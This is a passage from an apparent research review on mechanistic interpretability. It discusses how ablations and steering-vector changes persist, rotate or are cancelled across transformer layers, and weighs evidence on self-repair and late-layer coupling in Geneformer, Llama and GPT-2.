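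Rulli and colleagues also found that attention and the MLP tend to write the stage signal in opposite directions. They suggest that this opposition helps the model correct the signal. But the opposition is present in ordinary runs, so it could also be a fixed cancellation that shrinks any change along those directions. Comparing how fast small and large changes fade would be a good test, if the researchers measured the changes themselves as well as the probes' estimates.

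### Injected concepts that turn

*Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) found that later layers changed the direction of an added change without removing its influence. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a concept vector to their activations and to name the concept. In Gemma 2 9B, they added the vectors at layer 28 of 42 and tracked the resulting change. They defined the detection direction as the average change at layer 41 over the training concepts. For 18 concepts not used in training, the cosine similarity between the change and this direction rose from about 0.2 at layer 28 to about 0.75 at layer 41.

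A single formula, Av + b, where A is a matrix and b a fixed vector, predicted the change at layer 41 from the injected vector v. On new concepts, the predictions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.85 with the actual change, while rescaling v gave 0.44. The layers must therefore have altered the change's direction.

The researchers next injected the predicted change directly at layer 41. The model reported an injection with a probability of 0.503, almost the same as the 0.502 after an ordinary injection at layer 28. Injecting the original vector at layer 41 gave only 0.326. So by layer 41, the part of the change that matters for detection was no longer in the original direction.

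The cosines are good evidence of rotation, but they don't measure size, so they can't show how much of the change was also erased. They are weaker evidence that the concepts converge on one direction. The researchers defined the detection direction from changes at layer 41, so we would expect changes at that layer to resemble it more than changes at layer 28 do. The concept vectors also shared a component from the start, because the researchers made each one by subtracting the same average of 152 baseline words. Comparing the changes with one another at both layers would show whether they converge.

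The base model already turned injected vectors in a similarly predictable way, so the rotation isn't just a product of training the model to detect them. Detection also didn't help the models resist steering. In a test with vectors that promoted a particular wrong answer, Gemma 2 9B gave that answer in 14 per cent of cases before the training and 40 per cent after it. A change can therefore turn far from its original direction and still affect what the model does.

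The vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained for mathematics also produced changes that were soon almost perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers.

### Self-repair after an ablation

The evidence so far comes mostly from adding something to the residual stream. When researchers remove something instead, other parts of the model often make up for some of the loss, which is generally called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues used the term "Hydra effect" for cases in which a later layer compensates for the ablation of an attention layer.

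Ahmad and colleagues argue that most components that seem to back up an ablated one were already active before the ablation, rather than switching on in response to it. They summarise two earlier findings that support this view. One attention head in GPT-2 Small suppresses whichever token the model is about to predict, so ablating that head also removes the suppression. Some late neurons in other models counteract an earlier head, and they do so less when that head is removed.

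A single ablation can't show whether a later component switches on as a backup or always opposes an earlier component's signal. Suppose the signal has strength λ, which is 1 in an ordinary run and 0 after an ablation, and the later component contributes 1 − 3λ to the right answer. Its contribution rises from −2 in the ordinary run to 1 after the ablation, so it seems to have switched from opposing the right answer to supporting it. At λ = 0.5 it contributes −0.5, exactly halfway between, whereas a backup that switched on only after serious damage would still contribute −2.

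To test this, Ahmad and colleagues used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in one detail. In each of their four models, one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal for the verdict. They set these neurons to values between those for the true and the false statement, so that λ, the strength of the signal, ran from 1 (normal) through 0 (none) to −1 (opposite). They then measured the contribution of later components at each value of λ.

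Most of these contributions followed a straight line:

contribution = own part + γ × λ

The component's own part comes from sources other than the removed signal, and γ is the strength of its coupling to that signal. If γ is negative, the component opposes the signal. The researchers fitted each line at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9 per cent of the component's full range. They ran a similar test in GPT-2 Small on heads that take part in completing sentences with the right name. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven opposed the signal.

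The coupling also tended to be stronger where the later component's input weights lined up with the direction in which the main neurons write, which supports the view that γ is a fixed property of the network. Another proposed cause of self-repair is normalisation, which enlarges whatever remains in the stream when an ablation shortens it. It explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response in the components checked.

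The case for standing opposition is strong for these tasks but incomplete. Three of the ten heads didn't follow the line, and a straight-line fit to a few moderate doses can't rule out other smooth curves. The responses also levelled off beyond λ = −1, so the rule may fail for large interventions.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports two kinds of compensation occurring together. The researchers removed ten retrieval heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text, from Pythia-410M one at a time. As more were removed, the heads that normally suppress copying lost almost all of their suppressive effect, and the net contribution of backup heads grew. The loss of suppression is what Ahmad and colleagues would predict from standing opposition.

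When the researchers removed the retrieval heads' output only from the inputs of selected later heads, the copy-suppression heads still reduced their suppression, but the backup heads barely responded or contributed slightly less. The backup heads' usual response must therefore depend on changes that reach them through other components. That response could start at some level of damage or grow in proportion to it. Removing the retrieval signal gradually, as Ahmad and colleagues did with their neurons, would test which.

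### Heads that delete what earlier layers wrote

A head that suppresses the current prediction deletes part of what earlier layers have written to the residual stream, much like the neurons that Elhage and colleagues thought might clear space there. If an ablation removes what such a head would normally delete, the head stops deleting it, and this can look as if the network has repaired the damage.

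This kind of deletion shrinks changes along the signals that the head reads but leaves a random vector of the same length largely alone. Feature-specific error correction should do the reverse, so running both kinds of vector through the same layers and recording the total size of each would help show which mechanism dominates. Ahmad and colleagues' results favour standing opposition for the signals they tested, but those results measure contributions to the model's verdict, not the size of the change in the stream.

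Self-repair can cancel an ablation's effect on the output while increasing the change inside the model. Suppose the output is the sum of two numbers in the residual stream, and an ablation removes 3 from the first. If a backup component then adds 3 to the second, the output returns to its original value, but the change in the stream is now (−3, 3), with a length of about 4.2 instead of 3. The repair also extends the ablation's reach to features that depend on only the second number.

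Feature counts might partly reflect such repair. In the published Geneformer graph, about a fifth of the edges have a positive d, meaning that a later feature became stronger when the source feature was removed. This could happen because the later feature compensates for the missing one, or because the source feature had been suppressing it. To test these explanations, Kendiukhov could reduce a source feature's coefficient in steps instead of setting it straight to zero, and check whether the later features rise in proportion.

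## Why do changes made in early layers last?

Dilution and opposition from later layers can weaken a change, yet ablating a layer-0 feature in Geneformer still affects dozens of features 17 layers later. Such lasting effects have four plausible explanations, which predict different results, though more than one can be true of the same network.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The residual stream carries a copy of the change | The change keeps its direction, and later layers add what they normally add |
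| An early change passes more layers that can respond to it | The total effect grows with the number of later layers, though the effect on each layer need not |
| Later layers build on the early result | The change turns, and some effect remains even if the carried copy is removed |
| Later tokens read the change through attention | The change appears at tokens where nobody intervened, and undoing it at the source token comes too late once they have read it |

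### The carried copy

A pre-norm transformer adds each layer's update to the residual stream, so a change made in an early layer lasts unless a later layer removes it. If the change didn't affect later updates, it would reach the final layer in its original direction, but its direction often changes along the way.

In *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026), researchers tried to influence attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention. They edited the residual stream of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, just before layer 11. The edit was 2.5 per cent as long as the stream. When they made it one or two layers earlier, the resulting change was 3.0 or 3.5 per cent as long as the stream by the time it reached layer 11, but its effect on that layer collapsed or changed sign. In a similar experiment, they moved an edit from layer 1 to layer 0. The change that arrived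 at layer 1 had a cosine similarity of only 0.18 with the direct edit, so a single layer had turned most of it in another direction.

These measurements cover a few chosen directions, and the researchers didn't compare them with random ones. But the measurements show that a change can keep its size without keeping its intended effect.

### More layers that can respond

For four layers, the product from the first section is

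(I + J₄)(I + J₃)(I + J₂)(I + J₁)

Multiplying out the product gives 16 paths. The six that go through exactly two layers are J₂J₁, J₃J₁, J₄J₁, J₃J₂, J₄J₂ and J₄J₃. A change that enters at layer 3 has only four paths to the top. The last column of the table shows how much each group of paths contributes when a change of length 1 enters at layer 1 and every layer responds with a fifth of what it receives, in the same direction.

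| Layers the path goes through | Paths from layer 1 | Paths from layer 3 | Contribution from layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.0016 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 2.07 |

The change roughly doubles, and almost all of it travels along the short paths. A change that enters at layer 3 would grow only to 1.44.

This way of counting comes from Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. They studied image-recognition networks that, like transformers, add each block's output to its input. One of their networks had 110 layers, mostly grouped into 54 blocks of two. More than 95 per cent of its 2^54 paths go through 19 to 35 blocks. They sampled individual paths in the trained network and measured the gradient each carried back to the input. The gradient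 shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. Although a typical path is about 55 layers long, most of the gradient came from paths of 10 to 34 layers.

They also deleted blocks from trained networks. Deleting one block removes half of the paths, but in most cases it barely affected accuracy. In a network without skip connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting ten blocks left only about one path in a thousand, but the error rate was still only around 20 per cent. The number of paths is therefore a poor guide to their influence.

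Extra paths can also weaken a change. If each layer in the example subtracted a fifth of its input, a change from layer 1 would shrink to 0.41 and one from layer 3 only to 0.64. *AG-REPA* (2026), a paper on models that generate audio, uses the same product to argue that early layers have more influence. It warns that the product can amplify, preserve or weaken a change, and presents the argument as motivation rather than proof.

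The number of later layers can explain why an early change has a large total effect, but not why its effect on any one layer lasts. In Geneformer, a change made at layer 0 can reach the end of layer 17 by 2^17 paths (about 131,000), while a change made at layer 15 can reach it by only four. Yet ablations at layer 15 affect almost six times as many features at layer 17 as ablations at layer 0 do.

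### Later layers that build on the change

If later layers compute something from an early change, the effects can outlast the change's original direction. Sinii and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea with steering vectors they had trained for mathematics. Vectors at most layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved accuracy by similar amounts, so an early vector might turn into the vector that training would have found at a later layer and work the same way from there.

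The direction of the change suggests otherwise, because it soon became almost perpendicular to the vector trained for each later layer. Perpendicular vectors can still have the same effect, so Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15, constrained to be perpendicular to the original ones. None worked as well as the original. They conclude that vectors at different layers rely on different mechanisms. This is reasonable, but the control isn't exact. A trained vector is the same at every token, whereas a change that has passed through several layers varies from token to token and might have effects that no fixed perpendicular vector can.

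The mechanisms may differ, but they lead to similar results at the top of the network. After the last layer, the average changes produced by vectors at layers 0 to 26 had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with one another. The vector for the last layer was the exception, with a similarity of around 0.21 to the others. When an early vector's change passes layer 15, it is almost perpendicular to the layer-15 vector. The two still produce similar average changes by the end, so the layers in between must have changed the direction of at least one of them.

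A layer can change a steering vector's direction in the same way for every prompt. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) examines vectors that make a model refuse requests or comply with them. An attention head compares tokens to set how much weight each one gets, and separately transforms the information it takes from them. This transformation multiplies the steering vector by a fixed matrix, so each head gives it the same new direction on every input, though its length can vary. When the researchers held the attention patterns in every layer at their normal values, steering lost only about 9 per cent of its effect. Most of the effect must therefore come from the transformed information, and little from changes in the attention patterns.

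Some layers seem to turn information about particular words into something more abstract. Zhang and colleagues gave models sequences that followed the same pattern in different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". In the middle layers, the activations for the two versions became more alike. A classifier trained on one set of words could identify the pattern in the other set more accurately from these layers' updates, while the words became harder to identify. If the middle layers build the pattern from the words, a change to an early word feature could survive as a change in the pattern after the word feature has faded. But the researchers didn't follow such a change from layer to layer.

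### Later tokens that have read the change

Attention can also preserve an early change by copying information about it to other tokens. *Line of Sight* (2025) studies a language model that also accepts images, which it processes as a series of tokens. The researchers set the residual stream to zero at every image token, one layer at a time. This severely damaged the coherence of the model's text in the early layers but made almost no difference after layer 12. By then, attention had apparently already copied the necessary information to the text tokens. Steering vectors added at the image tokens also had less effect in later layers, which the researchers attribute to the same cause.

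A change at an image token can therefore last because it happens before the text tokens attend to the image tokens. The same change made later might remain intact at the image tokens without affecting the answer.

Attention can also undo an early change if the change is made at a token that collects information from other tokens. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions not to use a particular word. The researchers replaced the residual stream at one token position with the stream from a run without the instruction. In layers 0 to 17, this changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01, because later layers could read the instruction again from other positions. In cases where the model had obeyed the instruction, replacing the stream in the last two layers raised the word's probability by 0.24 and 0.38.

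Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found the same thing with a different intervention. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B ten examples of a task, such as English words with Spanish translations, followed by a new word. They then took the last token's activation from this prompt and inserted it into a run where the examples' answers had been shuffled. Inserting it at every layer from block 7 in Qwen or block 8 in Llama upwards made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 prompts. Inserting it only at the first of these blocks, which left the shuffled examples available to later layers, had less than 2 per cent of that effect.

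These results limit the claim that early changes last. An early change is likely to last if it is made at positions where the model stores information for later use, or if it covers every position that holds the information. A change at a single position may quickly lose its effect if the model can fill that position in again. The recovery that Rulli and colleagues observed in a diffusion language model fits this pattern, because the masks were still in the input.

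### Features for single words

Cho and colleagues, who ablated single-token features, argue that early ablations disrupt the layers that follow, while late ones change the output directly. They count a feature as single-token if it responds at least 30 per cent less to its second-strongest token than to its strongest, and if one complete word accounts for at least 60 per cent of its 20 strongest tokens. GPT-2 Small has 364 such features, and 91 per cent of them are in layer 0. In the Gemma models, they are spread over roughly the first five layers.

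This concentration can't explain the ablation results, because Cho and colleagues chose the features for those experiments differently. They looked for decoder directions that resemble one word's input embedding much more than any other's, and set a separate cutoff for each layer. The procedure selects features at every depth.

The table gives the study's average results for ablations in the first and last quarters of the layers.

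| Model and SAE family | Downstream disruption, early | Downstream disruption, late | Ratio | Change in the word's final logit, early | Change in the word's final logit, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 64,000 | 4,000 | 16 | −0.006 | −0.182 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GemmaScope | 29,000 | 4,000 | 7 | −0.020 | −0.262 |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 7,000 | 1,000 | 7 | −0.070 | −0.229 |
| Gemma 3 1B, GemmaScope | 400 | 100 | 4 | −0.010 | −0.043 |

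Early ablations have more later layers to affect, which could by itself account for a ratio of about seven. Only the first row clearly exceeds this ratio, while two rows match it and the last falls short. The study is therefore weak evidence that early ablations disrupt each later layer more than late ablations do. The score also depends heavily on which SAEs are used. In Gemma 3 1B, early ablations score more than 17 times as high with one SAE family as with the other.

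Cho and colleagues describe the early damage as a cascade, but it could also come from the copy of the change that is carried forward through the layers. They measured the damage with the logit lens, which applies the model's output scoring step at intermediate layers. For 89 per cent of the single-token features they checked, the decoder direction gives the highest score to the feature's own word. Subtracting such a direction lowers that word's score at every later layer, even if no layer responds to the change. This also helps explain the late results, because a late change passes through only a few layers before the model applies the same scoring step to produce its output.

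The results for the final logit support the other half of the claim. In all four rows, late ablations lower the word's score more than early ones. Possible reasons are dilution, cancellation by later layers, and smaller feature coefficients in early layers.

### Does the whole network depend on early features?

In Geneformer, the effects of interventions at layer 0 persist through later layers. Kendiukhov concludes from this in *Causal Circuit Tracing* that early features hold basic biological information the entire network depends on, and that the model passes this information on and transforms it rather than recomputing it at each layer.

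The feature counts can't establish this because they include responses to the carried copy. Kendiukhov also takes the large share of negative edges as a sign that later features depend on the information in earlier ones, but the carried copy can produce negative edges too.

Some of the published circuits have the same problem. In one, a layer-5 feature for DNA metabolism has negative edges to features with the same label at layers 6 and 10. Kendiukhov interprets these edges as a self-reinforcing process, but a copy of the feature that no layer changed could also produce them. In another circuit, a DNA-damage feature at layer 0 affects one at layer 5, which affects a cell-division feature at layer 17. The layer-0 feature also affects the layer-17 feature, and Kendiukhov calls this a direct connection that bypasses layer 5. But all the later layers ran again after the ablation, so this effect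 may have gone through the layer-5 feature.

The counts also don't rule out that the model recomputes some of the information the ablation removed. They fall with depth, which could happen if later layers gradually restored that information.

In Kendiukhov's second study, features at layer 17 consistently moved cells towards a more mature state, but those at the earlier layers tested did not. This is consistent with the claim that later layers depend on early ones, because layer 17 is next to the output and its features can affect it without passing through other layers. The study does show that how far a feature's effects travel is different from how much the feature controls the result.

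### Separating the copy from its use

To find out whether later layers use a change, researchers need to control the paths it can take. They can hold the later layers' updates at their normal values, which measures the direct effect. Or they can let the later layers respond and then subtract the copy of the change that was carried forward, which leaves only the responses.

Suppose an ablation changes the residual stream by (−2, 0), and a later layer responds by adding (0, −1). One downstream feature depends on the first number and another on the second, so the full ablation changes both features. If the later layer's update is held fixed, only the first feature changes. If the copy of the ablation's original change is subtracted instead, only the second changes. An ordinary count of changed features would be 2, which doesn't separate the effect of the original change from the effect of the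 later layer's response.

Path patching is a common version of this test. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) changed the output of one attention head in GPT-2 Small, held all the other heads at their original values, and recorded what reached a chosen later component. It then inserted only that recorded value into a final run. The MLPs were not held fixed, so a "direct" path can still pass through them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains why such a test is necessary. Changing whole components gives the same result whether component A affects the output only through component B or affects it directly while B boosts or cancels the signal.

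*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) describes how to isolate a component's direct path to the output by swapping its contribution only in the final residual stream. The later layers have already run by then, so the swap can't change their outputs.

No one appears to have published such a test for Geneformer, but it would be straightforward. Kendiukhov could repeat the layer-0 ablations while making every later sublayer add the same update as in the untouched run. Geneformer is probably a post-norm model, so the normalisation steps would still have to run on the changed stream. If about 200 features still responded at layer 5, the carried copy would be enough to explain the plateau. Subtracting this copy from the fully ablated run would show how many features respond to what later layers have computed. For the DNA-damage circuit, holding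 the layer-5 feature at its normal value and checking whether the layer-17 feature still weakened would be enough.

### Studies that removed the copy

Sinii and colleagues made such a comparison across one layer. They took the steering vector trained for the second-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and added it after the last layer instead, so that the last layer could not respond to it. The vector became less effective, but it still helped about as much as the vector trained for the last layer. When they added it between the last layer's attention and MLP sublayers, so that only the MLP could respond, it kept over half of its gain. So both the vector carried forward by the residual stream and the MLP's response to it contributed.

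Shih and colleagues did the opposite over longer distances by adding a steering vector at block 7 of Qwen or block 8 of Llama, then subtracting the same vector at a later block. Their vectors were average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. The subtraction left everything else that had changed in place, so if the model had already turned the vector into a representation of the task, the effect should have survived the subtraction.

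In all 14 cases, across four tasks, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the vector was subtracted late. The earliest block where subtracting it left much of the effect intact ranged from 22 to 24 in Qwen, which has 28 blocks, and from 18 to 25 in Llama, which has 32. So for most of the network, the effect still depended on the vector being in the stream.

The copy wasn't enough by itself either. When the researchers added the vector only after the final block, it had almost no effect. They don't rely on this group of results, because another comparison in the group missed a numerical tolerance they had set in advance. Together, the two findings suggest that layers keep responding to the carried copy until late in the network, and the early responses alone can't produce the answer.

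There are two reasons for caution. First, the vectors were 77 times as long as the natural difference between the correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, so smaller changes may behave differently. Second, subtracting the whole vector can remove too much. Hahami and colleagues found that injected changes lose much of their original direction in a closely related Llama model. If only half of the vector is left at block 15, subtracting the whole vector creates a new change half as long in the opposite direction. With vectors this large, the new change could itself disrupt the answer. Subtracting only the part that remains would avoid this.

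Another experiment in the same paper shows that later layers use an early change according to its meaning. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves among eight states and write down each state along the way. Each state includes a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. At layer 12, the researchers flipped the model's internal representation of this bit at the token where the model had written it, but left the token itself unchanged. If the model uses the edited value, its next state should be the one that the next move produces from the edited state.

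The model gave that result in 80 per cent of cases for one set of rules and 91 per cent for another, compared with about 2 per cent after random edits of the same kind. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the next move, the answer changed to match. A vector that only pushed the model towards a particular answer would not have had this effect.

The experiment also shows how storage and attention can work together. Under the first set of rules, blocking a single attention connection at layer 22 removed 94 per cent of the effect. That connection ran from the edited token to the one where the model predicts the next bit, so information from the edit had stayed at its token for ten layers before the model used it. Under the second set, four connections between layers 19 and 25 accounted for about 69 per cent of the effect. The researchers had trained the model to write out its states,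 so the result may not apply to features that models learn by themselves. For those, there is usually no known rule that predicts what a changed feature should do next.

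## Why can late layers be strongly coupled?

Most of the changes traced in Geneformer affect fewer features in later layers, but those made at layer 15 affect more. Ablating a layer-15 feature changes an average of 279 features at layer 16 and 336 at layer 17, the last layer. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov suggests that late layers are strongly coupled because the model is consolidating information for its output. Yet Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B barely changes what most later layers add to the residual stream.

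The Geneformer result has two parts, which may have different causes. The number of changed features is already high one layer after the ablation, compared with only about 190 to 220 for ablations at layers 0, 5 and 11. It then rises by a fifth.

### Few layers in between

A change made at layer 15 passes through only two more layers, so they have little opportunity to dilute or correct it. Activation plateaus are also weaker across fewer layers, which is why Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim intervened early and measured late.

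But the short distance doesn't explain either part of the result. Changes made at earlier layers reach fewer features even after one layer, and less dilution or correction would only make a decline slower, so it can't explain an increase.

The count of moved features can rise if layers respond to the change by adding new directions. Layer 17 responds both to the copy of the change carried forward and to what layer 16 has added, and this may move more features. But the same should happen after any source layer, and the count for layer 0 never rises above 215. If new directions cause the late rise, late layers must create more of them than early layers do.

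### What the layer-17 counts rule out

The layer-17 counts range from 58 for changes made at layer 0 to 336 for changes made at layer 15. The SAE for layer 17 may be more sensitive to any disturbance, but that would raise the counts from every source layer. It can't produce this difference alone, because all the counts use the same SAE, cells and thresholds.

The published totals also suggest that layer 17 doesn't respond unusually strongly to earlier sources. Layer-11 features average 1,033 edges over six later layers. Subtracting the 223 at layer 12 and the 145 at layer 17 leaves 665 for layers 13 to 16, or about 166 per layer, which is more than at layer 17. For layer-5 features, the same calculation gives about 114 per layer for layers 7 to 16, nearly twice the 62 at layer 17.

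This argument is much weaker against a small increase in sensitivity, since a factor of about 1.2 would turn 279 into 336. If the layer-17 dictionary raised every count by a fifth, the count for layer 0 would be 58 instead of 48, which would be hard to notice on a falling curve. The counts for layer 11 could even rise at layer 17. For example, counts of 200, 180, 155 and 130 at layers 13 to 16 would match the published total, before a rise to 145 at layer 17. Comparing the counts at layers 16 and 17 for every source would settle this, but the paper gives most of them only in a graph.

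Changing the dictionary can have an effect of about this size. Kendiukhov repeated part of the experiment with SAEs trained on several tissues as well as K562 cells. The counts were 18 to 21 per cent higher for most pairs of layers, but 8 per cent lower from layer 11 to layer 17. These SAEs exist only for layers 0, 5, 11 and 17, so we can't tell whether the counts would still rise after layer 15 with the new dictionary.

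The layer-15 ablations may be larger than those at earlier layers, or the chosen features may be unusually influential. Either would raise the counts at both layers 16 and 17, but wouldn't by itself explain why layer 17 has the higher count.

A cause at the source and one in the dictionary could together produce the whole pattern. Suppose a typical ablation changes 200 features in each of the next two layers, ablating at layer 15 raises both counts by 40 per cent, and the layer-17 dictionary raises the count there by a further 20 per cent. The counts would then be 280 at layer 16 and 336 at layer 17. These almost exactly match the published values, and the example assumes no special connection between the late layers.

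The rise is also based on only 30 source features and two downstream layers. It amounts to about 1,710 edges, and the most connected layer-15 feature has 3,257. That feature would account for the entire rise if 774 of its edges went to layer 16 and 2,483 to layer 17. Such a split would be extreme, because the feature would affect over half of the live features at layer 17, but the paper doesn't report how any feature's edges divide between the two layers.

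scGPT shows no sign of strong late coupling. Of its three source layers, layer 8 has the fewest edges per later layer, although it is the closest to the output. Kendiukhov also measured which features tend to be active together in different layers. In scGPT, the share of features with a strong link to a later layer fell from 95.7 per cent between layers 0 and 4 to 62.9 per cent between layers 8 and 11. In Geneformer, the share was highest between layers 11 and 17, at 99.8 per cent, which Kendiukhov takes as a sign that information flow increases towards the output. However, it was at least 97.4 per cent for every pair tested, and a feature needs only one strong link to count, so the increase means little.

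### Components that work on the same predictions

Late layers might also be coupled because they work on the same output. The evidence comes from language models, where many late neurons raise or lower the scores of particular tokens.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared each neuron's output weights with the vector the model uses to score each token. Most neurons affect token scores in no clear pattern. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a small set of tokens, while suppression neurons strongly lower the scores of a small set. In five versions of GPT2-medium, both types were concentrated in the later layers. The paper also describes entropy neurons near the output, which affect the model's confidence more than which token it prefers.

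*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found a similar order in 11 models. Prediction neurons appear around the middle of the network and are most common about 85 per cent of the way through, after which suppression neurons outnumber them. In Microsoft's Phi models, prediction neurons make up nearly 15 per cent of a layer and suppression neurons 25 per cent. Prediction neurons become rarer in the last tenth of the network, yet the output keeps approaching its final form, sometimes faster than before. The researchers speculate that this is a separate final stage, which they call residual sharpening.

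Prediction and suppression neurons could couple late layers if they read the same directions that they write. If a feature raises the score of one token, a prediction neuron in the next layer might respond by raising it further, and a suppression neuron might respond by lowering it. Ablating the feature would change what both neurons write, and later features related to that token would change too.

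The change needn't grow for this to happen. If it has length 1 and the next layer's response has length 0.5, the new squared length is

1 + 0.25 + cos θ

where θ is the angle between the change and the response. The change becomes shorter whenever the cosine is below −0.25. At −0.6, its length falls to about 0.81, even though the layer responded strongly and may have moved features that the original change didn't affect. Strong late coupling is therefore compatible with the findings of Jaca and colleagues, whose model's MLPs stretched disturbances most near the top while the change as a whole shrank.

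A later paper, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025), gives some support to the idea that late neurons read what they write. It compared neurons' input and output weights. In later layers it found depletion neurons, which write against the direction they read. The late enrichment neurons it examined in detail wrote something with the same meaning as what they read, so they seem to reinforce existing predictions. The researchers infer these roles from weights and case studies, and leave the ablation tests to future work.

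*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) looked for prediction and suppression neurons in models that run one block of layers several times. Most of these models had them mainly in the final layers, which run only once. In one model, Ouro, they also appeared in the repeated block. The pattern was similar to the one in ordinary models, which suggests that these neurons tend to form wherever the network prepares its output.

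But components that work on the same prediction don't necessarily depend on one another. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* compares late layers to an ensemble whose members vote on the output. If one neuron adds 2 to a token's score and another adds 3, the total is 5 whether or not the second neuron receives the first one's output. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that later layers replace about 60 to 80 per cent of the tokens that early layers rank first. The later layers could make these revisions independently of one another, as Csordás and colleagues think the late layers of Llama mostly do.

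Nobody appears to have looked for such neurons in Geneformer. Kendiukhov calls layers 15 to 17 "prediction-focused", but mainly because fewer of their features match known biology, more of their features are dead, and the SAEs reconstruct these layers less well. None of these metrics measures how the features affect predictions. Like BERT, Geneformer applies another nonlinear step between its last layer and token scoring, so its late directions may correspond to outputs less directly than those in GPT-2.

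### Larger updates and an unusual last layer

Late layers could also respond more because they add larger updates to the residual stream. The few late layers of Llama 3.1 70B that strongly affect later tokens are at the very top, where updates grow again relative to the stream. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* reports that the norm of MLP outputs peaks in the final layers of all 11 models.

A layer may add the same large vector in both runs, however, so a large update doesn't necessarily mean that the layer is responding to the intervention. Nobody has published the size of Geneformer's updates at each layer, so it's unclear whether they grow near the end.

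The final layer may also be a special case. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured at the second-to-last layer because they consider the last one atypical. No later layer reads the final layer's output, so it can discard information that only a later layer would use and rearrange the rest for scoring output tokens. This could reduce the effect of early features while the layer still responds strongly to features that already relate to the output, which would fit the layer-17 counts.

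This possibility is a serious problem for the claim of a late trend, because layer 17 is Geneformer's last layer. Without it, ablations at layer 15 have only one downstream count, which is not enough to show a rise. Ablations at layer 13, measured at layers 14, 15 and 16, would show whether counts begin to rise before the last layer.

### Why Llama looks different

The results for Geneformer and Llama conflict less than they seem to, because Geneformer's feature counts include the carried copy and ignore the size of each response, while Llama's layer-skipping ratio excludes the copy and measures size. If an ablation in Geneformer changed layer 17's update by only 2 per cent, hundreds of features could still respond consistently enough to be counted, but the same change in Llama would make the layers look nearly independent.

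The interventions also differed in size, since Kendiukhov removed one feature while Csordás and colleagues removed everything a layer adds. This makes the contrast more striking, because we would expect the larger intervention to produce the larger response.

The models' training might also matter. Llama learns to predict the next token. Kendiukhov says Geneformer does too, but ran it with BERT's software for filling in hidden tokens, so it almost certainly learned to predict hidden tokens from the context on both sides, which is called masked training. Masked training alone doesn't explain the difference, because Siji and colleagues found that skipping late layers had little effect on subsequent layers in ESM2, a masked protein model.

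The position of the normalisation step is a better candidate explanation. ESM2 is masked like Geneformer but pre-norm like Llama. Sun and colleagues trained a small language model with the remaining combination, autoregressive and post-norm.

| Model | Training task | Normalisation | What happens in late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Next token | Pre-norm | Skipping one barely changes most later updates |
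| ESM2 | Hidden tokens | Pre-norm | Skipping one has little effect on later layers |
| Sun and colleagues' 130-million-parameter model | Next token | Post-norm | Removing one costs more accuracy than removing an early layer |
| BERT-Large | Hidden tokens | Post-norm | Removing one costs more accuracy than removing an early layer |
| Geneformer | Hidden tokens | Probably post-norm | Ablations at layer 15 change the most features per later layer |

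In this small set, late layers matter more in the post-norm models, whatever the training task. One reason may be that the stream in a post-norm model doesn't grow over many layers, so late updates are larger relative to it. But the comparison is indirect, because a late layer can be important for accuracy without affecting the layers after it. The models also differ in size and data.

Studies of pre-norm language models fairly consistently find weak late effects. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also found that layers in the second half have much less influence on later layers, and that larger models have more layers that contribute little. Unlike Csordás and colleagues, it found that these layers also have less influence on the final predictions. Zhang and colleagues found that dependence was strongest away from the first and last layers.

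### A test that would decide

Kendiukhov could test whether Geneformer's late layers are strongly coupled by ablating the same 30 features in layer 15 while holding the updates of layers 16 and 17 at their normal values. Only the normalisation steps would then run on the changed stream.

If the counts stayed near 279 and 336, the carried copy would be enough to explain both, and the rise would come from how the last normalisation step and the layer-17 dictionary treat that copy. If only the layer-17 count fell, to 279 or below, the last layers' response would be causing the rise. A sharp fall at both layers would be the best evidence for Kendiukhov's view that late layers are strongly coupled.

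Running the same test on single features in the second half of Llama would make the two models comparable. If ablations there also changed many features, and most of those features still changed when the later updates were held fixed, Llama's late layers could be nearly independent despite their high feature counts.

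## Could the feature dictionary create the depth pattern?

Every layer of Geneformer has its own SAE, so counting responding features at 17 later layers means using 17 different dictionaries. If features in some dictionaries respond more readily than in others, the count could rise or fall with depth even if the model processes the change the same way at every layer. The TopK rule can also turn a tiny change in the ranking of features into large changes in their coefficients. And because the dictionaries are separate, a single direction carried through the layers can be counted again at each one.

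### Small changes at the TopK cutoff

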